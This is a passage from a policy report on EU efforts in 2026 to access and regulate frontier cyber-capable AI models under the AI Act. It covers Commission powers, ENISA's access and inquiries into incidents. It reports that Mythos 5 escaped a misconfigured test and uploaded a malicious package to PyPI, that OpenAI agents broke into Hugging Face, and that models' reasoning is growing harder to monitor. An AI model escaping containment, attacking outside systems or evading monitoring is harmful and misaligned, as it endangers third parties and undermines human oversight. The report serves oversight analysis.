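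The second example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The Code gives reasoning that is harder for people to read as an example of information to include in the Model Report. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The evidence for both OpenAI examples comes from its public system card, which does not show how much more the company told the AI Office.

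The third example shows a larger gap in the Code, which requires external evaluation but does not entitle any particular public body to carry it out. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Under the Code, a developer can decline one institute's request and still comply by choosing another qualified evaluator.

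Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy, a common list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers make value judgements. Developers would match each decision to an entry on the list and state the principles behind it. The Office could then compare, for example, how different companies count refusals or decide when to stop testing. Developers could still choose their own thresholds, so the proposal would make weak standards easier to spot without prohibiting them. Its value would depend on how specific the answers were, since companies could fill in every entry with the same general language.

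## How EU bodies sought access to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers were not due to begin until August. Until then, EU officials could only ask, and Anthropic and OpenAI could choose whether to give them a meeting, a briefing, information about particular software flaws, or use of the model itself. ENISA had no hands-on access to a Mythos model until September, when it gained access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

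### Project Glasswing and the first briefings

Members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and each new user adds an account that somebody could steal or misuse. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic repeatedly cited this potential for misuse when it limited access, and did not intend to release Mythos Preview to the general public.

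The same reasoning supports starting with the largest software makers, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, its European customers benefit too. But that reasoning does not explain why the first group included no EU authority. An agency that helps defend hospitals and power grids also needs to know which attacks are about to become easier, and the British AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

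The Commission's AI Office had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025 under the voluntary Code of Practice, as Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier explained in ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

The Commission's first confirmed gain was a briefing from Anthropic on technical details of the preview's cyber capabilities and risks. Valdis Dombrovskis, the European Commissioner for Economy, described the briefing on 4 May, according to Denuit's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. He said the two sides had also discussed whether European companies, particularly banks, could gain access to "cyber-resilience" tests. The same day, Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, called for a European response that would provide access to such models while ensuring adequate security.

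In a briefing, officials learn only what the developer knows and chooses to share. Details of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found would have been more immediately useful, because ENISA could have acted on them without running the model. But a list of unfixed flaws is dangerous if it leaks. According to ICTbusiness, the EU had made only limited progress in obtaining such details by early June.

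### The parliamentary session of 6 May

The European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection discussed the matter on 6 May. Parliament's *Order of Business* (2026) lists an "exchange of views" on the risks of advanced AI systems such as Mythos, though press reports often called it a hearing. The EU AI Act Newsletter names the invited speakers as Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy; Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology; Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office; and an ENISA representative.

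Anthropic declined the invitation, reportedly because it came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Sioli told the committee the AI Office had held some discussions with the company but had not obtained access to Mythos. She also spoke of "our analysis of the model", which in her view had shown significant capabilities. The two statements are compatible because the Office could analyse Anthropic's briefings, published documents and other people's test results without running the model itself.

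Sioli said the model's hacking skills had grown because its other capabilities had grown too, so other developers' models would soon have similar skills. This was a reasonable inference, but her staff could not check it with their own experiments. She hoped Anthropic would take all the precautions in the Code before any public release of Mythos, but she did not claim that the restricted release had broken the law.

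She said that from 2 August the Commission could request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in Europe. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports her remarks and the frustration of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). The liberal group Renew Europe and The Left regretted Anthropic's absence. The Austrian liberal Anna Stürgkh warned of large-scale attacks on hospitals and banks. Leïla Chaibi of The Left doubted that the EU's rules could deal with similar open-source models, which she thought developers in China and elsewhere might produce within six to twelve months.

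Other speakers doubted that access to Mythos mattered so much. Hans de Vries, ENISA's director of operations, expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". He pointed out companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. The Dutch liberal Bart Groothuis blamed most of the risk on outdated software that organisations should have replaced. Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general at the Commission, wanted countries to apply existing cybersecurity law first. Six of the 27 Member States had still not adopted national laws to implement NIS2, the EU directive on the security of essential services.

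These points count against the idea that Europe was defenceless without Mythos Preview. For example, a hospital that runs unsupported software needs to replace it whichever model an attacker uses. But these points do not address the complaint that EU authorities had to judge a new threat mainly from its developer's description.

Thirty MEPs from six political groups made that complaint in a letter to Virkkunen in May, asking for ENISA to get access. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* describes a plenary debate on 19 May in which the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to use its market power and intelligence capabilities to obtain Mythos "at any cost". Virkkunen answered that existing law already provided the tools to deal with such models, but that the EU had to implement it fully.

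### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI offered the Commission access on its own initiative to GPT-5.5 Cyber, its new model for cybersecurity work. Regnier confirmed the offer on 11 May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) calls the model simply GPT-5.5.

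George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission with the offer. He said the company was also contacting Member States and wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. OpenAI also had a commercial interest. LaCasse describes competitors presenting themselves as alternatives while Anthropic's position remained uncertain.

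The offer was voluntary, and as of 11 May the Commission did not yet have access. Regnier said that access would let the Commission follow the model's deployment and address security concerns, but the Commission had not decided who would receive it. He named three candidates: ENISA, the AI Office, and DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office and a cybersecurity directorate.

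By then the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic. Regnier called them good exchanges but would not speculate about access. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, he avoided the question and said an outcome like the one with OpenAI would be ideal.

The EU had pushed for access since April, according to heise online, but five weeks later the Commission would not confirm that it had made a request. Anthropic clearly knew that European officials wanted the model, but it is less clear when they first asked for it, who would have used it, and whether Anthropic turned down a specific proposal.

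### The offer to ENISA and the problem of secure access

The Commission sent officials to San Francisco for a visit on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and to request access for the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic offered access on 31 May, an ENISA spokesperson told Pulcini in *Cybersicurezza*. Bloomberg Law reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, so the offer was for access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own programme.

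Anthropic was widening the programme at the same time. In early June it announced another 150 organisations in 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The expansion made it harder to defend ENISA's earlier exclusion on the grounds of the programme's size, since a programme that large could include a European agency. It also made the security argument more specific, since Anthropic could admit more users if it trusted their precautions.

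After Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, an ENISA source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that access was not yet confirmed. Around 10 June, the agency's spokesperson told Pulcini that ENISA had not used the model because the two sides still had to agree on the terms. These statements contradict some reports that ENISA already had access. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) said Anthropic had given ENISA access at the start of June, and CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) listed the agency among the organisations Anthropic had shared Mythos with.

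The remaining problem was how to use the model safely. In May Politico asked Regnier what safeguards the Commission was preparing, since access could itself be a security risk in the wrong hands. He promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. In June the Commission still needed internal procedures and safeguards before anyone could start using the model, according to it-daily's *Anthropic Opens Mythos AI Hacking Model to EU Review*.

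#### Who would hold the access

Il Sole 24 Ore reported on 1 June, citing EU sources, that the Commission had chosen ENISA to have access to Mythos. The choice made sense for defensive work, because ENISA's specialists deal with software flaws and cyberattacks. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so if it found that a developer had underestimated a model's dangers, the AI Office would have to decide how to respond.

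#### Which systems the tests would use

The negotiators also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to Financial Times sources cited by heise online.

Suppose ENISA wants to know whether the model can break into software that EU institutions use. If the model runs on the developer's servers, ENISA has to send it code or connect it to a test network. The developer might then be able to see sensitive code and a list of unrepaired flaws. ENISA could use public or invented targets instead, but the results would reveal less about the EU's own weaknesses. The developer also has reason to keep some records, since they help it detect a stolen account or an attack.

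A separate testing environment, which did not exist in June, would reduce these risks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the Commission and ENISA are planning one with the Joint Research Centre and expect it to be ready by the end of 2026.

#### Who would run the tests

The Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied in writing that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, adds that ENISA supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit.

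These numbers do not show how many people could test an advanced hacking model, because the safety unit also handles other risks and other companies. In April, Politico reported that officials within the AI Office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the US order

While ENISA was still negotiating over Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two newer models on about 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that passed sensitive requests on high-risk subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked these safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for a small group of qualified partners.

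The release of Fable 5 may have changed the EU's legal position. Fable 5 had European users, so Anthropic had probably placed it on the EU market. Techzine describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same model with different restrictions. On the Commission's reading, Anthropic's duties would also cover Mythos 5 if the two shared a pre-training run. The Commission could not make this argument about Mythos Preview in April, and it does not appear to have made it publicly in June.

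On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both new models, citing national security. The order also covered Anthropic's employees outside the United States. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, the company shut both models down for everyone because it could not reliably separate users by nationality. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed online.

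Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic απενεργοποιεί κορυφαία AI μοντέλα μετά από εντολή των ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that the company believed officials feared a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from searching software for flaws. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible, narrow jailbreak. It disagreed that this justified recalling a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users, and called the affair a misunderstanding. The government did not publish its evidence, so the public cannot judge the dispute.

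The Commission had no obvious legal answer, because the AI Act lets it restrict a dangerous model in Europe but does not oblige a foreign company to supply its models. Regnier said on 14 June that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. A day later, Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026) and urged the EU to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Renew Europe reacted more harshly, condemning the decision and blaming President Trump for it (Aziz-Rohlje, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, 2026).

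On 25 June, Virkkunen told Bloomberg that she had raised the ban with the Trump administration herself and had also spoken with Anthropic. She argued, according to PYMNTS, that Europe needs advanced models because they can detect weaknesses in technology supply chains. According to Omni's *Efter AI-stoppet*, she had visited Washington that week. She was making a diplomatic request for the US to relax its export rules, and the AI Act gave her no right to insist.

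The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine. No public account shows that Virkkunen's intervention caused the change. Anthropic had also been negotiating with the US government, and White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* credits the change to the company's work to address the government's concerns.

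European customers therefore regained access to the commercial product, but ENISA still had no Mythos model. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had not led to "effective access" and promised to intensify the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

### Anthropic before the MEPs in July

Anthropic appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July. The MEPs had again asked for Heck, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff who had joined in April. SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*, citing Politico, reports that the MEPs were annoyed and worried that a technical expert could not answer their policy questions, and that some wondered whether he was reading out AI-written answers. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak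 told Politico that the hearing showed Anthropic did not care about Europe.

Van Sparrentak asked what the company was doing to protect people in Europe and to prevent anyone from using the model as a weapon for geopolitical gain. Greenberg pointed to Project Glasswing, whose members had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in its first month. He said he expected competitors to release similarly capable models within months, and promised to work with the US government on a framework that would give customers and governments abroad more predictability.

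The figure of 10,000 supports Anthropic's case that a restricted release can do much defensive work quickly. It would be more informative with counts of the flaws that were serious, those the members had repaired, and those in software that European services depend on. Greenberg's forecast supports both sides. If rivals were only months behind, Anthropic had good reason to start repairs early with the firms best able to make them, but European authorities also had only a few months to prepare.

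Sioli told the same hearing that the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI contained a blueprint for organising access to models, including how to choose trusted users. In the spring negotiations, the Commission had been asking for a model before deciding who would use it and how, a weakness the plan addressed.

### ENISA's access to Mythos 5

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews noted that this came three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. Techzine reported that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defensive purposes.

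Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites the Commission as saying that ENISA would not receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1. The British institute had not received it either, according to a person familiar with the matter, so the restriction was not specific to the EU. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing. Testers using a version that refuses some requests could underestimate what the model can do.

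ENISA had already received OpenAI's most advanced models. In remarks reported in La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*, Regnier named only the latest, GPT-6 Astra. His wording suggests, but does not confirm, that GPT-5.5 Cyber was among the earlier ones.

| Model | ENISA's position by 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Offer on 31 May, no confirmed use |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hands-on testing under way |
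| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | Offer to the Commission in May, use by ENISA likely but unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hands-on testing under way, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September |

The Next Web's comparison of one week with five months exaggerates a real difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had been talking to the Commission about access since May, so ENISA probably had working arrangements before Astra appeared. OpenAI was also releasing Astra more widely, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5 to vetted users.

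Anthropic was responsible for only part of the delay. It made ENISA an offer 54 days after announcing Mythos Preview, and that wait was largely its own choice. Another 102 days passed before the Commission confirmed access to Mythos 5. During that time the two sides argued over the type and scope of access, the EU lacked a secure way to use the model, and the US order stopped all use for 18 days. Business Standard reports that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after the order ended. The public record does not show how much each of these problems contributed to the delay over the summer.

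Because of the wait, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after the model had caused a security incident outside Anthropic's systems. On 9 September, the day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. Mythos 5, one of the four, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository.

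### Whether the AI Office tested either developer's model

There is no public evidence that the AI Office tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5 Cyber. Sioli said in May that the Office had no access to Mythos. Regnier said that month that the Office might receive OpenAI's model, but he named only ENISA in his September statements about Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Office has some experience of testing. The European Commission says it contributed to an earlier joint exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that tested AI agents for cybersecurity risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This shows that the Office can take part in technical evaluations with partners, but not that it examined either developer's cyber model in 2026.

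ENISA could pass its findings to the AI Office, but neither body has said whether the terms of access allow this. The terms permit only defensive use, which clearly covers looking for flaws in European software but may not cover collecting evidence for a possible fine against Anthropic. If the terms rule out sharing, the AI Office would have to obtain its own evidence from the company.

Article 55 of the AI Act places duties on providers and gives regulators no access to models, though The Next Web presents ENISA's tests as an early example of the system the article was meant to create. The Commission attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not say it had used its new powers under the Act. In June, CEPS had described the EU as "queuing" for access to a threat against its own infrastructure, and argued that the AI Office should be able to evaluate hacking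 abilities in-house.

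## The Commission's enforcement powers and their use since August 2026

ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic agreed to provide it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to models that the AI Act covers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's overview, lists the Commission's powers over model providers: requesting information, evaluating models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. By 4 December 2026 the Commission had publicly confirmed using only the power to request information.

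The Act describes these powers briefly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August, sets out much of the procedure.

### Structured dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider about a model before requesting information, access or corrective measures, but it does not have to. Declining to take part is not a ground for a fine. A provider still has reason to attend, because a good explanation of its safeguards might spare it a more demanding request.

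A request for information is binding. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. This could include test results, incident records or an explanation of how a company protects a model against theft. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

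Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no standard deadline. The Commission must consider the provider's interests when setting a deadline, and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons in time. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answers.

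The main weakness of this power is that the company being examined supplies the evidence. A false answer can lead to a fine, but the AI Office first has to discover that it is false, which may require testing the model.

### Evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate models that carry systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It does not have to request information before such an investigation. In both cases it must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's consent.

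Suppose the Office doubts a developer's claim that its model cannot break into well-defended networks. The Commission adopts a decision specifying the access it needs, the conditions and the deadline. API access might be enough to repeat the developer's own tests. To find out whether the model hides abilities, evaluators might also need its source code, its weights (the trained parameters) or access to the servers that run it.

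The implementing regulation allows all of these. The Commission can require access that matches or exceeds what the provider gives its own employees. It can also set minimum speeds, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Evaluators could therefore probably demand a version without the safeguards that make a model refuse hacking requests, although the regulation does not mention such safeguards.

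The Commission may require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity where necessary to protect the evaluation. During the Mythos talks, the two sides had to agree on how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see. In a formal evaluation, the Commission can largely decide this itself. However, evaluators who work without logs need strong security of their own, because the developer is less able to spot a stolen account.

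The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's information security. The provider can object that an expert is not independent or qualified, but it cannot veto the appointment.

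A demand for weights could also conflict with American law. An order like the one Anthropic received in June, which excluded foreign nationals, would presumably exclude Commission officials and most of their experts. The Commission could fine a provider for refusing access, but the provider still could not lawfully hand over the model.

### Restriction, withdrawal and interim measures

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, but the word is misleading, because a provider that fails to comply can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure:

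- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

This list does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider has no copyright policy, the Commission can request that it adopt one. If the provider's safeguards against hacking are inadequate, the Commission must evaluate the model before it can request better ones. But the text does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws the model, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. The wording therefore makes a severe measure easier to request than a milder one. A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

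The provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, such as limiting the model's hacking functions to vetted users. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could be quicker than ordering measures, but the AI Office would still need the technical knowledge to judge whether the commitments would work.

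The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, a power that does not appear in Articles 91 to 93. The Commission can use this power in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation.

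A provider could challenge the legal basis for this power. The Act authorised the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an order that blocks a product arguably goes beyond that. The Commission could reply that its proceedings would achieve little if a dangerous model stayed on sale until they ended. This makes practical sense but does not fully explain why a power this strong appears only in an implementing regulation.

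### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a company for withholding information even if it never shows that the company's model was unsafe. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

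The 3% limit is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum fine lags behind a fast-growing AI company's revenue.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts named by the provider can normally read the unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the provider. This lets the defence check the evidence without exposing other companies' business secrets.

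The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after it ended if it was continuous. Any step in the investigation, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

### Models that are not on the EU market

Two articles on The Next Web disagree about whether the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it can. A month later, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Europe has no pre-release check and that the evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market.

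The legal text mostly supports Constantin. Article 92 does not mention release, but it requires "the provider" of the model concerned to give access, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market. *Article 101* on artificialintelligenceact.eu attaches the same definition to the rule on fines, so the limit applies there too. The Act also does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

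Stan's statement is correct in some narrower cases. The Commission treats versions from one pre-training run as a single model, so if one version is already on the EU market, the AI Office could demand access to a stronger one before the company releases it. The Commission might also use interim measures to block a launch, but only if the developer appeared to have already broken the Act, for example by failing to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model that it planned to sell in Europe.

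| Power | What it can reach if a model is not on the EU market |
|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | The AI Office can invite the developer to talk, but cannot compel it to |
| Request for information | Related facts that the Commission needs to assess a model already on the market |
| Evaluation | Probably only versions from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Supply in the EU, but not use elsewhere |
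| Interim measures | Possibly a planned EU launch, if there is evidence of an infringement |
| Fines | Breaches of duties that already apply to the company |

The power to request information probably reaches furthest in practice. Most leading developers have at least one model on the EU market, and the AI Office can ask how they used that model to build newer ones. A company might refuse to answer questions that concern only an unreleased model, arguing that they are not necessary to assess its compliance.

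The AI Office can also learn about unreleased models from the people who work on them. The European Commission announced a secure tool for people who work with model providers to report possible violations. A report would not give the Office a right to test an unreleased model, but it would help the Office ask better questions about the provider's other models.

### The requests of August and November 2026

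The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a report on a Ukrainian news site, lists the two areas the requests covered: safety and security, and copyright and transparency.

Virkkunen later told four journalists in Lisbon that the largest companies had to explain which measures they had in place, how they used external experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the companies had answered and the AI Office was analysing the replies. She did not say how many had replied, so it is not publicly known whether every recipient did or how complete the answers were.

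These are sensible first questions because the answers let the AI Office compare companies. If only one developer failed to find a qualified outside evaluator, for example, its explanation would deserve a closer look. But the questions are mostly about procedures, so good answers would not show that a particular model is safe.

#### Questions about the safety incidents

The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though sources differ on when. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people saying the Commission contacted both companies in October. On 17 October, Constantin relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was already investigating them. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent specific questions "last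 Friday", which was 6 November.

These accounts are compatible if the Office approached the companies in October and sent more detailed questions on 6 November. Only the November date comes from a named official. It is not publicly known whether the October contact was a formal request under Article 91. The word "investigating" in the October report does not mean the Commission had opened formal proceedings.

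Virkkunen said the Office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report by the news outlet Rapporteur with further details from a Commission spokesperson. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

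Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but said that the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press rather than from the companies. She also said that these and other companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on self-reporting, because the Code's reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

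By 4 December, the Commission had confirmed that it had received replies from both companies and was assessing them. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the detailed questions, but KultureGeek is a small French technology site and gives no source for the date.

### The reported investigations

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its unnamed sources said this could happen in December or slip to January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". By then the Commission had announced no proceedings, evaluations, corrective measures or fines under its powers over general-purpose models.

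Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, not that either company had broken the law. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model or require measures without opening proceedings, so it could still investigate during a delay until January. It can also close proceedings without a fine and reopen them later if, for example, a company gave it misleading information.

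Bloomberg's sources also indicated that, despite the Act's research exemptions, the Commission could argue that the incidents amounted to a failure to assess risk during internal research. It would still need to link the failure to a model that the Act covers.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, shortly before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct that month would be retroactive. The Commission could argue that the duties had applied since August 2025, but it would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after 2 August 2026, such as an inadequate risk assessment or a missing incident report.

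The Commission would also have to show intent or negligence, and the two companies' cases differ on this point. KultureGeek reports that OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in internal software infrastructure. In the Anthropic incidents, a misconfiguration at Irregular, its testing partner, gave the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulated environment. Anthropic might find it harder to deny negligence, since somebody could have checked the connection before the test. It could reply that Irregular made the mistake, but Article 55 places the duty to assess and reduce risk on the provider. For OpenAI, the question would be whether it should have expected its agents to find unknown flaws when it was testing their hacking skills.

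### The AI Office's capacity

The AI safety unit has over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, or little more than one specialist for each of the 30 or more companies that received requests. This ratio understates the Office's capacity, because only some of these companies build systemic-risk models and other units can handle copyright. But a thorough evaluation could take several specialists weeks, and the Office may need to examine several models from the same company.

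The Office can draw on outside help:

- The Commission can appoint the scientific panel's 60 members as evaluators directly, without an open call.
- The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a separate contract lot for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.
- The Commission can create a standing list of independent experts and appoint evaluators from it without a new selection procedure.
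- Professor Abate, an engineer and computer scientist whose background appears in a European Commission notice, supports the Office's scientific work, including model testing.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many contracted testers it has or how many of its staff can run evaluations. It is also unclear how much time panel members can spare. The panel's 60 members are advisers and cannot replace a permanent testing team.

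Outside evaluators must also meet the Act's standard of independence from providers, which could narrow the choice further. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider their recent contracts with any provider, but evaluators usually gain experience with unreleased models by working with the companies that build them, as Irregular did with Anthropic. The Office may therefore have to choose between evaluators with the most relevant experience and evaluators with no ties to the industry. Hiring more of its own specialists would reduce this problem, but that depends on the EU's budget.

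The planned secure testing environment was not due until the end of 2026. Until then, the Office would probably have to evaluate models on the providers' own servers. According to Uuk, the AI Board's next meeting is expected in early March 2027, but the Act does not appear to require the Office to wait for a meeting to consult the Board about an evaluation.

### Calls for full enforcement

In an open letter in November, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the European Council, where EU heads of state and government meet, for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk's summary of the letter describes an "escalation ladder" that would lead from the information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal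 from the market.

They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, such as those about compute use and test results. This is the letter's strongest argument. The AI Office could fine a company for a misleading answer, but that threat is a weaker deterrent if the company doubts that the Office can tell when an answer is misleading.

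There is also a case for starting enforcement gradually. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first steps are always requests for information, although the Commission can open investigations. In the year before enforcement began, the Commission held technical compliance dialogues with providers to improve how they assess and reduce risk. Engineers may speak more openly in such meetings than in proceedings that could end in a fine. Many of the Act's terms are vague, and a badly prepared first case could give a court reason to interpret them narrowly.

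But those dialogues did not prevent the summer's incidents or give the Commission a full account of them. The law also does not always require the Commission to act slowly. The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk straight away, so it could test one of the models involved in the incidents, if that model is on the EU market, while the Commission decides whether to open proceedings.

The Commission also has to consider relations with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could increase tensions. The risk of US retaliation would be a reason to build a case carefully, but there is no public evidence that this concern has delayed a case. Virkkunen noted that several US states are also investigating, which makes it harder to present the EU's questions as an attack on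 American business.

The political pressure may also be changing. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global AI rules with Congress, but expected this to take time. The Commission might hold back on enforcement to protect those talks. However, it would also have more to offer American legislators if it could share findings from its own evaluations.

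## Why models reach Europe late and what the delay changes

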